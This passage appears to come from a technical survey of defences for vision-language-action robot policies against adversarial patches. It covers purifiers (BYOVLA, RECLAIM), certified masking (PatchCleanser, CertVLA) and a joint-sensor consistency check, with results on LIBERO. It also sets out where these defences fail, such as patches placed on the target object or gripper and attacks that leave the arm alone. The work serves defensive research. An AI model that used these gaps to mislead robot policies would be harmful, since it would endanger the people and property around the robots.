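A purifier for a robot can also use the policy itself as a measuring instrument. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, did this with BYOVLA, short for "Bring Your Own VLA". Their aim was to cope with clutter and unfamiliar backgrounds, and their tests included no adversarial patches. The procedure has four steps:

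1. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives the first image and the instruction and lists the objects and background areas that don't matter for the task.
2. A segmentation model finds the outline of each one.
3. BYOVLA disturbs each region separately, blurring objects and adding noise to backgrounds, and runs the policy on the original and the disturbed image. It then computes the average distance between the two sets of predicted movements.
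4. If the movement changes by at least 2 mm for an object or 1 mm for a background, BYOVLA edits the region. It removes objects by inpainting and gives backgrounds a neutral colour.

The probe needs only the policy's outputs, so it works even on a policy whose parameters are secret. On a real arm, the small policy Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials in a tidy scene. Adding five irrelevant objects lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points, and BYOVLA restored it to roughly the original level.

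Removing every irrelevant object, without the sensitivity test, did not restore Octo's performance. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training images contained such clutter, so a scene with large inpainted areas resembled them less than the cluttered scene did. With OpenVLA, the selective and complete edits both recovered 20 to 25 of the 40 points lost. The evidence for editing sparingly therefore comes mainly from the Octo trials, but it is consistent with the problems other purifiers have when they edit too much.

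BYOVLA would have two weaknesses as a defence against patches. First, it edits only what GPT-4o lists as irrelevant, and GPT-4o often overlooked some pot lids on the stove. It might also never list a patch stuck to the target object. Second, the probing and editing take about two seconds, so Hancock and colleagues normally did them once, at the start of a rollout. Repeating them at every step did not help in their static scenes, but doing them only once would miss a patch that came into view later.

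### RECLAIM

Zhu and colleagues designed RECLAIM for patches, and it uses no outside models. Its inputs are the camera image, the instruction, the joint positions, and the known shape of the robot and position of the camera. It also uses the frozen policy's attention and action-token probabilities, so unlike BYOVLA it needs access to the policy's internals. It doesn't need a clean version of the image or any information about the patch, but it does need normal images recorded beforehand to set some of its thresholds.

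**Finding candidate regions.** RECLAIM divides the image into a grid and tracks how much attention each cell receives over time. It favours cells whose attention is high and steady, then discounts attention that the robot's own body can explain:

E_i = Z_i · exp(−γ G_i) / Σ_j Z_j

Z_i is the steady attention on cell i, and G_i, between 0 and 1, is how fully the arm and gripper should cover that cell according to the joint positions. Zhu and colleagues set γ to 1, so a cell that the robot covers completely keeps about 37% of its score. The target object's score isn't lowered this way, because the joint sensors don't show where the object is. RECLAIM then groups the highest-scoring cells into at most five rectangular regions.

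**Comparing edits.** RECLAIM then tries nine edits, among them several strengths of grey and blur, median filters, and a simple form of inpainting called Telea. With five regions, that makes up to 45 edited images. The policy processes each one, and RECLAIM scores the result:

J = r + λ · ΔH / (s + |ΔH|)

The term r is the fraction of the region's attention that the edit removes. ΔH is the drop in the entropy of the action tokens, which is positive when the policy becomes more certain of its next movement. The constant s is a scale taken from normal images, and λ is 0.3, so a change in certainty can shift the score by at most 0.3 and the score depends mostly on r.

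A high score isn't enough to accept an edit, because hiding the bowl that the robot is reaching for would also remove attention from a region. A different kind of edit to the same region must also leave the policy's attention spread over the rest of the scene in nearly the same way as the first. If no edit passes this agreement test and the remaining checks, the policy receives the image unchanged. The agreement test is an indirect safeguard, since it measures whether two edits have similar effects, not whether the region contains a patch. A policy can also be certain and wrong, so greater certainty doesn't prove that a movement is correct.

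**Keeping the edit.** RECLAIM runs this full procedure only once every 20 steps. In between, it keeps applying the chosen edit as long as the robot hasn't moved into the region and the policy still produces valid actions. It also stores up to three recently edited regions for 120 steps. At the next full run, it rescores these regions on the current image and compares them with the new candidates.

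### Recovery under attack

Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM on all 40 tasks of the four LIBERO suites, with two starting positions per task and three patch positions for each. This gave 240 rollouts per attack. They ran PAD on the same rollouts, and APEX on the Object and Goal suites. OpenVLA's success rates under UADA, in per cent, and the average time per control step were:

| Defence | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | All | Time (ms) |
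|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 265 |
| PAD | 26.7 | 61.7 | 56.7 | 18.3 | 40.8 | 2,420 |
| APEX | – | 41.7 | 53.3 | – | – | 6,264 |
| RECLAIM | 38.3 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 38.3 | 52.9 | 549 |

OpenVLA succeeded in 68.8% of clean rollouts, so RECLAIM recovered about three quarters of the success rate lost to the attack. PAD did surprisingly well for a method built for object detectors. APEX did worse than PAD on both suites, although it had done better in most detector tests. Rankings on detectors may therefore not hold for robots.

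RECLAIM's edits also matched the patch more closely than PAD's. They changed 6.9% of the image on average, compared with 11.0% for PAD, while the patch itself covered about 5%.

With the same settings, RECLAIM raised the success rate from 3.3% to 53.8% under EDPA, from 0% to 54.6% under UPA-RFAS, and from 8.8% to 38.3% under UPA. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on the details of one attack. But Zhu and colleagues generated all the patches in advance and did not test RECLAIM against an attacker who knows about it.

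They also removed parts of the method one at a time, which shows where the 52.9% comes from:

| Version of RECLAIM | Success under UADA (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.9 |
| No discount for the robot's outline | 50.4 |
| Telea inpainting as the only edit | 47.9 |
| Grey as the only edit | 37.5 |
| Every candidate region painted grey, without scoring | 7.1 |
| No memory | 4.2 |

The discount for the robot's outline helps little overall, although it added almost 12 points on the Goal suite. This test still used a separate rule that rejects regions overlapping the robot, which may have had some of the same effect. Scoring the edits matters far more, because painting over all the candidates hides too much of the scene that the policy needs.

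The version without memory lost nearly everything, even though it searched for the patch at every step instead of every twentieth. Its edits overlapped the patch by 17%, compared with 51% with memory. Removing the memory also removed the rule that keeps an edit in place for 20 steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of remembering old regions from the value of keeping a good edit in place. Removing the rule seems likely to account for much of the loss, since an edit that comes and goes exposes the policy to the patch again.

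The result is much weaker on NORA, another VLA. UADA lowered its success rate from 61.3% to 37.1%, and RECLAIM raised it to 40.1%. That three-point gain could be due to chance at this sample size. The exact figure reported, 40.12%, also isn't a whole number of successes out of 240, so the defended and undefended figures probably come from different numbers of rollouts. RECLAIM clearly helps OpenVLA, but there is little evidence that it helps other policies.

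### Losses when there is no attack

Zhu and colleagues ran 80 rollouts with no patch, and 240 each with two harmless patches of the same size as the adversarial one. One was plain grey and the other contained the UADA patch's pixels in random order. The success rates in per cent were:

| Image | Defence | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 85.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 68.8 |
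| Clean | RECLAIM | 85.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 67.5 |
| Grey patch | None | 80.0 | 76.7 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 67.9 |
| Grey patch | RECLAIM | 58.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 28.3 | 59.2 |
| Shuffled patch | None | 70.0 | 83.3 | 81.7 | 43.3 | 69.6 |
| Shuffled patch | RECLAIM | 63.3 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 18.3 | 61.3 |

Clean success hardly changes overall, but on the Long suite it falls from 50% to 30%. With only 20 clean rollouts per suite, that is a drop from ten successes to six, which on its own could be chance. Chance is unlikely, though, because success on Long also falls by 25 points with each harmless patch, over 60 rollouts per condition. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small editing errors accumulate over the longer tasks.

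The grey patch alone lowered the undefended policy's score by less than one point, so most of the loss in those rollouts came from RECLAIM. The area RECLAIM edited overlapped the harmless patches by an average of only 0.8% for grey and 1.5% for shuffled pixels, so when it intervened, it was mostly editing some other part of the scene.

*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) also shows how much harm a needless intervention can do, though it edits the policy's internal activations instead of the image. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and found a feature that becomes active when a UADA patch is in view. When a simple classifier detects a patch from the activations, the system subtracts part of that feature.

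On the Long suite, with the patch appearing ten times per rollout, this raised π0.5's success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%, but SmolVLA's only from 6.2% to 7.6%. When Horiba and colleagues subtracted the feature all the time, success on clean images dropped from 54.4% to 35.2% for π0.5 and from 41.4% to 19.0% for SmolVLA. When the classifier switched the edit on and off, π0.5 lost nothing on clean images, while SmolVLA still lost almost five points. The gains are small compared with RECLAIM's, but the two methods can't be ranked from these figures because the attacks and policies differ.

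RECLAIM averages 549 ms per step, about twice the undefended time and less than a quarter of PAD's. The PAD figure is for a version that Zhu and colleagues sped up, and they estimate that the original would take 10.6 seconds per step. RECLAIM takes 263 ms on an ordinary step but 5.9 seconds on each full decision. The simulation pauses during those 5.9 seconds, whereas people and objects around a real arm would keep moving. A patch that appears just after a full decision can also affect the policy for up to 19 steps before RECLAIM checks for it.

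### What lies behind the patch

Finding a patch exactly does not reveal the part of the scene it covers. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, measured the effect of this loss by placing a plain grey patch at random positions in OpenVLA's images. The patch covered 5% of the image and was not adversarial, but success fell from 68.8% to 48.2%. A purifier that perfectly located an adversarial patch and painted it grey would produce the same images, and so the same result.

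The grey patch did almost no harm in Zhu and colleagues' rollouts because they put all their patches on the background. RECLAIM's 52.9% therefore applies to scenes where the patch hid little that the robot needed. An attacker may choose a more harmful spot. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* places patches where the instruction's words draw the most attention, which is often on or near the task's objects. On the Goal suite, this worked better than random placement.

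Inpainting doesn't solve the problem, because it fills the gap by extending whatever surrounds it. This works if the patch lies on an empty table. But if the patch covers the bowl, inpainting may also produce an empty table, and the policy can't detect from the edited image that a bowl is missing. The robot can locate a hidden gripper from its joint sensors, but it needs an earlier image or another camera to locate a hidden bowl.

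## Masking schemes that come with a guarantee

Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM against patches made in advance, and such a test can't show how well a defence will work against future patches. Patches keep getting stronger. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, undefended OpenVLA-OFT completed 92% of clean rollouts on LIBERO's Long suite and 40% with a UPA-RFAS patch in view. A newer attack, DRIFT, cut the success rate to 8%. A developer who had tested the policy only against UPA-RFAS would have overestimated its success rate under DRIFT fivefold.

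A certificate avoids this weakness because its proof covers every patch up to a stated size. Useful guarantees are hard to prove for robot policies.

### Covering every position

The schemes described here blank out one part of the image, then another, until every place where a patch could lie has been under a blank, or mask. If masks are m pixels wide and each starts s pixels after the last, at least one of them completely hides any patch up to

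p = m − s + 1

pixels wide. An image n pixels wide needs ⌈(n − m)/s⌉ + 1 masks in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. Take an image of 224 pixels, masks of 75 pixels and a stride of 38. The masks then cover patches of up to 38 pixels, and each direction needs five of them:

```
mask 1     0–74   ###################
mask 2    38–112            ###################
mask 3    76–150                     ###################
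mask 4   114–188                               ###################
mask 5   149–223                                       ###################
patch    100–137                           ==========
```

Mask 3 hides all of this patch, while masks 2 and 4 each leave part of it visible. No mask would fully hide a 39-pixel patch on pixels 37 to 75, because it would extend past both mask 1 and mask 2. In two dimensions, five positions across and five down make 25 square masks.

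A square 38 pixels wide covers 2.9% of the image. Xu and colleagues used patches 50 pixels wide, which are too large for these masks. With 25 masks, each mask would have to be 84 pixels wide to cover such a patch.

### Double masking for image labels

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, used covering masks to protect image classifiers, which give each picture a label such as "dog". *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, still ranked it as the leading certified defence for single labels. It works as follows:

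1. Apply each mask in turn and record the classifier's label. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, take a mask whose label differs from the majority's. Leave it in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If the label stays the same throughout, output it. If it changes, reject it and try the next dissenting mask.
3. If no dissenting label survives, output the majority label.

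The proof needs one condition, two-mask correctness, which means that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one first-round mask hides it and gives the correct label, so the first-round labels can't all be the same wrong one. A wrong minority label fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the first-round mask that hides the patch passes the second round, because the patch stays hidden under every second mask and the classifier gives the correct label each time.

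Developers can check the condition by trying every pair of masks on labeled test images. With 36 masks and a patch covering 2% of the image, it held for 62.1% of images in ImageNet, a standard 1,000-class dataset. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, within one percentage point of the undefended classifier's.

An attacker limited to one square patch of that size cannot reduce accuracy on those pictures below 62.1%. Xiang and colleagues also ran real attacks on 1,000 of the images to show how accuracy measured in a test differs from a guaranteed minimum. A modest attack left accuracy at 77.2%, and a stronger one, with twice as many optimisation steps and ten patch positions instead of one, lowered it to 69.9%. The certified accuracy for the same images was 63.6%, regardless of which attack was used.

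### Why actions need a different rule

Exact agreement between predictions on masked images is a poor test for robot movements. Masking an empty corner of the table may change a predicted movement by a fraction of a millimetre, so 25 masks can produce 25 different actions with no attacker present. There is then no majority action, and every clean image looks attacked. OpenVLA reduces the problem by sorting each of an action's seven numbers into bins, but all seven bins still have to match, even though neighbouring bins mean almost the same movement.

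Later masking schemes for labels have the same limitation. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) dropped the second round by placing masks so densely that several of them hide any given patch. In their main tests, six masks did so, and when the labels disagreed, the method returned a label that appeared exactly six times. They report 75.5% certified accuracy, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. It isn't clear why a wrong label could not also appear exactly six times, since the attacker can influence every prediction in which the patch is still visible. The single round also requires many masks, 1,176 at the 2% setting by their formula. In any case, the method counts identical answers, which continuous actions rarely provide.

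A robot also needs a guarantee that covers a long series of decisions. In April 2026, Li and colleagues still listed certified robustness over whole trajectories as an open problem.

### CertVLA's agreement rule

CertVLA, which Lu, Peng and colleagues published in August 2026, asks whether actions are close instead of identical. Let A_i be the action chunk that the policy predicts with mask i on the image, and A_ij the chunk it predicts with masks i and j together. For each pair, the method computes

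z_ij = d(A_ij, A_i) / (Q_ij + ε)

Here d is the distance between two whole chunks, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Q_ij is the scale for that pair of masks, based on how much the two predictions differ on clean images. The scale is needed because some masks change the prediction more than others. Hiding the gripper, for example, is likely to change the movement far more than hiding a bare stretch of table. Lu, Peng and colleagues set Q_ij at the 95th percentile of the clean-image differences so that a few extreme cases don't inflate it.

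CertVLA accepts mask i if z_ij is at most τ for every choice of second mask j, with the same threshold τ for all pairs. The robot then executes A_i. The second masks serve only as checks, so the policy acts on an image with one masked region rather than two.

Suppose the patch in the diagram is at the center of the image, where mask 13 of the 25 covers it. Suppose also that the patch makes the arm swing to the right, and that the tolerance is 3 mm for every pair. Mask 1, in the corner, leaves the patch visible, and the policy predicts a move of 12 mm to the right. Adding mask 13 changes the prediction to 10 mm to the left, so mask 1 fails. With mask 13 alone, the policy also predicts 10 mm to the left, and no second mask shifts that by more than 2 mm, so mask 13 passes and the arm moves 10 mm to the left.

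If no mask passes, the robot executes a fallback action, and the rollout permanently loses its certificate.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method for turning past scores into a guarantee about the next one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) traces it to decades of work by Vovk and collaborators. Lu, Peng and colleagues score each clean calibration rollout by

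S = max_t min_i max_j z_ij

where t runs over the policy's decisions. S is the smallest threshold at which every decision in that rollout would have had an acceptable mask. In the standard procedure, the developer sorts the n scores and sets τ to the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. A new clean rollout of the same kind then passes with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration rollouts and α = 0.1, for example, τ would be the 90th smallest score.

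### What the theorems prove

When CertVLA accepts mask i, it has compared A_i with the prediction under every second mask. One of these, say j*, hides the patch completely, whichever one it is. The accepted action therefore satisfies

d(A_ij*, A_i) ≤ τ (Q_ij* + ε)

and A_ij* comes from an image without a single attacked pixel. So the executed chunk lies within a known distance of a prediction from which the patch was erased. Mask i itself may leave the patch in view, but then the patch has moved the action by no more than the tolerance. If every decision in a rollout passes, the statement holds for the whole rollout, even if the patch changes position between decisions.

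The inequality holds however τ is calibrated, though a badly chosen τ makes the tolerance uselessly wide or the test too strict. The patch must also fit under one mask at every decision. A sticker looks larger as a wrist camera approaches it, so it may stop fitting.

A movement can be close to a patch-erased prediction and still be wrong. If the patch is stuck to the bowl, the mask that erases it may hide the bowl as well, and the certificate then guarantees only that the movement is close to what the policy would predict without seeing the bowl. The tolerance is also widest for the pairs of masks that change the policy's predictions most on clean images, which probably include those over the gripper.

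To get from consistent actions to a completed task, Lu, Peng and colleagues assume dual-mask rollout correctness, which means that every rollout whose actions stay within the tolerance of patch-erased predictions ends in success. Under this assumption, a certified rollout must succeed. The assumption resembles PatchCleanser's two-mask correctness but is much harder to check. A classifier's developer can test every pair of masks on an image, but each slight change in a robot's movement leads to a different next image, and nobody can run all the resulting rollouts. Experiments can only refute the assumption, by producing a certified rollout that fails. The main results report defended successes and certified successes, but not certified failures.

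### Policy calls per decision

With 25 masks, a decision takes at least 25 policy calls, one with the accepted mask alone and 24 with a second mask added. If the method has to work through all the masks, it takes 325 calls, 25 on images with one mask and 300 on images with two, since the order of the masks makes no difference.

Fewer masks would mean fewer calls, but each mask would have to be larger. PatchCleanser's formulas give these figures for a 38-pixel patch:

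| Masks | Width of each (pixels) | Share of image under one mask | Calls at best | Calls at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 131 | 34% | 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 100 | 20% | 9 | 45 |
| 25 | 75 | 11% | 25 | 325 |
| 64 | 61 | 7% | 64 | 2,080 |

Lu, Peng and colleagues found that using more, smaller masks greatly improved OpenVLA-OFT's success under attack. π0 also performed well with large masks, but both policies received more certificates with small ones.

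An undefended OpenVLA step took 265 ms in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so 25 calls in a row would take 6.6 seconds and 325 would take 86 seconds. OpenVLA-OFT takes about 0.11 seconds per call and decides only once every eight actions, but each decision would still take 2.8 to 36 seconds. Running masked images in parallel on several graphics cards would shorten these times. Xiang and colleagues also suggest checking only some of the frames in a video, but a certificate for a robot's whole rollout requires every decision to pass.

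Defending against two patches at once would require pairs of masks instead of single masks, so the checks would place up to four masks on an image. With 25 masks, there are 15,275 such combinations. The guarantee also becomes much weaker, even for classifiers. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of a sample of ImageNet images against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

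### Results on LIBERO and on a real arm

Lu, Peng and colleagues tested four policies under physical patch attacks, including the UPA-RFAS attack of Lu and colleagues. Each cell gives defended success and then certified success, which counts only successful rollouts in which every decision passed, in per cent:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned | 96 / 96 | 96 / 64 | 96 / 94 | 88 / 76 | 94.0 / 82.5 |
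| OpenVLA-OFT | 98 / 98 | 94 / 94 | 98 / 98 | 86 / 86 | 94.0 / 94.0 |
| π0 | 82 / 36 | 92 / 84 | 86 / 61 | 74 / 66 | 83.5 / 61.75 |
| π0.5 | 96 / 72 | 97 / 89 | 84 / 68 | 86 / 77 | 90.75 / 76.5 |

These success rates are much higher than RECLAIM's 52.9%, although the two experiments used different patches and conditions. OpenVLA's row also reflects some retraining, because Lu, Peng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on images with two masks. Xiang and colleagues found that similar training on partly covered pictures doubled one classifier's certified accuracy on small images, from 39.4% to 78.8%.

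π0 and π0.5 often succeeded without a certificate. One uncertain decision is enough to lose it, and these two policies generate actions from random noise, which may add variation that has nothing to do with the masks.

PatchCleanser's 62.1% holds for any patch within the limit, because Xiang and colleagues computed it from clean images and all pairs of masks. Lu, Peng and colleagues instead counted certificates while particular patches were in view, so a different patch could make more decisions fail the agreement test and lower the certified share. Still, no patch within the limit can make the actions in a certified rollout stray beyond the tolerance.

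The same method worked against adversarial textures, which are optimised patterns spread over an object's surface. π0.5 succeeded in 94.5% of these rollouts and was certified in 88.5%. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 78.0%, but only 40% on the Long suite.

On a real arm with one fixed camera and one on the wrist, π0.5 picked up and placed an object in nine of ten trials without a patch and four of ten with a patch. CertVLA raised the number of successes with a patch to six, three of them certified. An improvement of two trials in ten could easily be chance, so there is hardly any evidence yet that the method works outside simulation.

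### The calibration level

Lu, Peng and colleagues set α to 0.5 for their main results, so the conformal guarantee is only that at least half of clean rollouts will pass. That is a low rate when there is no attack.

The guarantee sets a minimum pass rate, but the true rate shouldn't be much higher. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) restates a known upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which applies if no two scores are equal and the new case resembles the calibration cases. With 99 calibration rollouts, between 50% and 51% of clean rollouts should pass. Yet in the table, 94% of OpenVLA-OFT rollouts succeeded under attack, and all of these earned a certificate.

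These figures are hard to reconcile. The threshold τ may be looser for the test rollouts than α = 0.5 suggests, perhaps because the calibration rollouts were longer or more difficult, or because there were very few of them. A looser threshold certifies more rollouts but guarantees less about each one, so the 94% is difficult to interpret without the tolerance in millimetres and degrees.

The 50% is also an average over all rollouts, so clean rollouts of one task might nearly always pass while those of another nearly always fail. *A Gentle Introduction* notes that no method can give such a guarantee for each particular situation without assumptions about the data.

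Lowering α would let more clean rollouts pass but would widen the tolerance. An operator who keeps α at 0.5 has to decide what the robot does when a decision fails the test. Stopping could interrupt up to half of clean rollouts, and continuing with the fallback action means moving the arm without a guarantee.

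## Checking the camera against joint sensors and other cameras

CertVLA and most purifiers look for an attack within the camera images, which the attacker can change. A robot also measures the angle of each joint with encoders inside the arm, which a printed patch doesn't affect. A computer can use these angles and the known shape of the arm to work out where the arm should appear in the picture. If the policy's vision features put the arm somewhere else, a patch may be the cause. This check doesn't require knowing what the patch looks like.

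Checking the camera against joint sensors only works against patches that disturb how the policy sees its own arm, but many patches do. Fu, Jiang and colleagues argue in *VLA-Hijack* (2026) that a VLA has to find its arm in the image before it can plan a movement. When they pasted an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot arm into the camera image, OpenVLA's failure rate on the Spatial suite rose from 16.0% to 66.2%. A patch of random noise raised it only to 26.8%.

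They then optimised a patch to weaken the features of the real arm and to resemble an arm. The patch, made using one version of OpenVLA, caused an average failure rate of 61.6% across 11 other policies, compared with 37.5% for the best older attack. It was much less effective against CronusVLA, a policy that uses several successive frames, with failure rates between 12% and 28%. Some policies therefore seem to depend less on finding the arm in the current image.

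### From joint angles to a discrepancy score

Wang, Xu and Li noticed a similar effect with UADA. Its patches produce strong arm-like features where the patch lies, although the attacker optimised them only to cause wrong movements. The policy in effect sees a second, phantom robot. Their defence, visual-proprioceptive consistency, looks for such a phantom without any retraining or examples of attacks. It works as follows:

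1. **Find where the arm should be.** The developer samples points on the surface of the wrist, palm and gripper from the manufacturer's 3D model. At each step, the joint angles determine where these points are in space, and the camera's calibration determines where they fall in the image. Every grid square that contains at least one point belongs to the expected outline.
2. **Find where the policy sees the arm.** Beforehand, the developer collects vision features from 1,000 clean training images per LIBERO suite. One Gaussian distribution describes the features of squares inside the outline and another those of the background. For a new image, each square k gets the score

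   R_k = D_B(z_k) − D_R(z_k)

   where z_k is the square's feature vector, and D_B and D_R are its squared distances from the background and robot distributions. These are Mahalanobis distances, which allow for how much each feature normally varies. A high score means that the square looks more like robot than background. A softmax turns the scores into weights w_k that add up to 1.
3. **Measure the disagreement.** The discrepancy is

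   D = √( Σ_k w_k · d_k² )

   where d_k is the distance from square k to the nearest square of the expected outline, and 0 inside it.

Suppose that on a clean image 98% of the weight lies inside the outline and 2% lies two squares away. D is then √(0.02 × 4), or about 0.3 squares. If a patch eight squares from the arm attracts 30% of the weight, D rises to √(0.3 × 64), or about 4.4 squares. D also rises if a patch only suppresses the real arm's features, because the weights must still add up to 1 and more of the weight therefore falls elsewhere in the image.

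When D exceeds a threshold, the system looks for the squares responsible. It computes how strongly each pixel affects D, averages this over 16 noisy copies of the image, and ignores the arm's expected outline because the real arm affects D too. It then masks the most influential square, recomputes D, and continues with the next square until D falls below the threshold or it reaches a fixed limit. To mask a square, the system makes the vision encoder's attention skip it, rather than repainting pixels as RECLAIM does.

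### Detection and false alarms

Wang, Xu and Li's score separates attacked from clean images very well. For seven patch attacks on OpenVLA, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one averaged between 0.990 and 0.999. For three patch attacks on π0, this probability was between 0.986 and 0.998. Deep kNN, an image-only detector that measures how far an image's features lie from those of normal images, did slightly better on π0.

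Checking the camera against the joint sensors helps more when the attack looks natural. With a second robot arm in the scene, this check scored 0.974 on OpenVLA and 0.950 on π0, while Deep kNN fell to 0.781 and 0.713.

An operator needs a fixed threshold. Wang, Xu and Li set theirs without using any attacks, by pasting random noise patches into clean images and choosing a threshold that fewer than 5% of these harmless images exceeded. At this threshold, the check detected 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean images. On π0, it detected 93.8% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 0.9% of clean ones.

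These rates are per image, and a rollout contains hundreds of images. On the Long suite, the false alarm rate for OpenVLA was 2.3%, which would be about 12 false alarms in a 520-step rollout. The check also missed about 8% of the attacked images there, so the patch would still affect some steps. Both errors are less serious than they may seem, because an alarm only makes the system mask some squares for one step.

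It is less clear how many false alarms a change of lighting would cause. Wang, Xu and Li tested the check with the altered lighting and backgrounds of LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of the benchmark, without recalibrating it. Attacked images still scored higher than clean ones with a probability of at least 0.905, and usually above 0.97. But this measure only compares attacked and clean images taken under the same altered conditions. If dim light raised every score by the same amount, the measure wouldn't change, but a check using a threshold set under normal light might flag clean images constantly. Wang, Xu and Li don't report the false alarm rate at the fixed threshold, which an operator would need.

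### Recovery in simulation and on a real arm

Wang, Xu and Li ran 100 rollouts per suite for each attack. Averaged over the four suites, the success rates in per cent were:

| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, with check | π0, no defence | π0, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| UADA | 0.0 | 64.3 | – | – |
| UPA | 4.8 | 61.5 | – | – |
| TMA | 0.0 | 64.5 | – | – |
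| EDPA | 0.3 | 62.0 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.0 | 63.0 | 76.3 | 91.5 |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0 | 62.3 | 21.3 | 89.3 |
| Second robot arm | 4.0 | 60.3 | 45.3 | 83.0 |

With the defence, OpenVLA's success rate stays within eight points of its clean rate under every attack in the table, and the defence does not lower its success rate on clean images. Under UADA, RECLAIM recovered about three quarters of the loss, and the consistency check recovered about 94%. The two experiments used different patches, so the gap between the methods is uncertain. For π0, the results for VLA-Hijack and the second arm are the most informative, because the other two attacks did little damage even without the defence.

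Masking a patch can't restore what it covers, so such a complete recovery suggests that the patches in these rollouts hid little that the robot needed. Results may be worse when the patch is on the target object.

In the real-world test, OpenVLA controlled a WidowX arm with one fixed camera and had to put a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a UPA patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The check detected the attack in all 20 attacked trials. The improvement from 5 to 16 is too large to be chance, which makes this better physical evidence than CertVLA's gain of two trials in ten. However, the test covers only one task and one kind of patch.

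Wang, Xu and Li call their method lightweight but give no timings. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, recommends that researchers report the delays that defences add. Detection should add little computation, because it reuses features that the policy already computes. Masking takes more. A 50-pixel patch touches 16 to 25 of OpenVLA's grid squares, and the system reruns the vision encoder after masking each one, in addition to running it on the 16 noisy copies. If a patch stays in view, this could happen at almost every step.

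### Calibration and trusted sensors

The method assumes that the joint readings are correct, which is reasonable if the attacker can only put up a sticker, but not if the attacker has broken into the robot's controller.

The check also depends on knowing the camera's position. If somebody knocks the camera, the expected outline no longer matches the picture. Wang, Xu and Li present this as a benefit, because the check can detect a displaced camera. A rotation of 3° gave a detection score of 0.849 on OpenVLA, and 5° gave 0.948. However, the check cannot distinguish a displaced camera from an attack. It would mask squares in both cases, and if the outline is misplaced, those squares could cover the real arm. If the camera has moved, an operator would want to recalibrate it instead.

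A second robot can cause the same confusion, because the check treats an extra arm as an attack and two identical arms may work side by side in a factory. The developer would have to add the second arm's outline to the check, using readings from that arm's joint sensors.

The formula also assigns a distance of zero to squares inside the arm's expected outline, so a patch stuck to the gripper would add nothing to D. The search for suspicious squares skips that area too. Wang, Xu and Li moved patches to 50 positions and found that detection remained good within one or two squares of the arm. Their results by distance start at one square, so they don't cover a patch on the arm.

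### Attacks that leave the arm alone

Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge a more basic limit. The discrepancy stays small when an attack changes how the policy sees an object but not how it sees the robot. The sticker with the word "cup" beside a bottle would probably go undetected, because the arm looks normal and is where the joint sensors place it, even as the policy reaches for the wrong object. A decoy that resembles the target would probably go undetected too. They tested neither attack, but the score doesn't measure whether the policy has identified the right object.

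They note that such attacks may require detailed knowledge of the task and its objects, which could stop the same attack from working on other tasks. That offers little protection against printed words, because the attacker needs only a plausible guess about the task, and it may offer little against some patches. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, the attacker puts a printed patch under the object they want the robot to mishandle. In six tasks with two objects each, the experimenters moved the patch under the second object. Across five policies, only 10 of 300 rollouts succeeded, but in 87% of the failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. It could evidently still control its arm with the patch on the table. It is unclear whether the consistency check would detect this patch.

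Policies also differ in how much they need to see the arm. *VLA-Trace* covered parts of the image on the Object suite, where π0.5 normally succeeds in 95.8% of rollouts. It still succeeded in 94.8% with the gripper painted black, perhaps because the black silhouette shows where the gripper is. Success fell to 64.0% when background replaced the gripper, and to 7.8% when background replaced the target object. An attacker therefore has more to gain from disturbing π0.5's view of the target than its view of the gripper, and the joint sensors can't locate the target.

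### Adding a camera to the policy

A second camera could show the target from another side. Many newer policies already have one on the robot's wrist, and they seem to resist EDPA better. EDPA lowered success by 74.7 points on OpenVLA, which has one camera, by 62.0 on OpenVLA-OFT and by 31.4 on π0. Xu and colleagues suggest that the additional views may help, but caution that the three policies also differ in other ways.

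They also optimised a separate patch for each camera, because they couldn't calculate how one physical patch would look from both. *One Patch, Many Policies* solves that problem. Its attack, called OAPA, uses a printed square 25 cm wide that lies on the table. During optimisation, the attacker's software calculates the patch's perspective in both views and hides whatever parts an object covers. The experimenters optimised it on FastWAM, a different kind of robot policy, and transferred it to OpenVLA-OFT and π0 without using any information from inside those policies. The success rates in per cent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, were:

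| Attack | Policy | Clean | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA | OpenVLA (one camera) | 74.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
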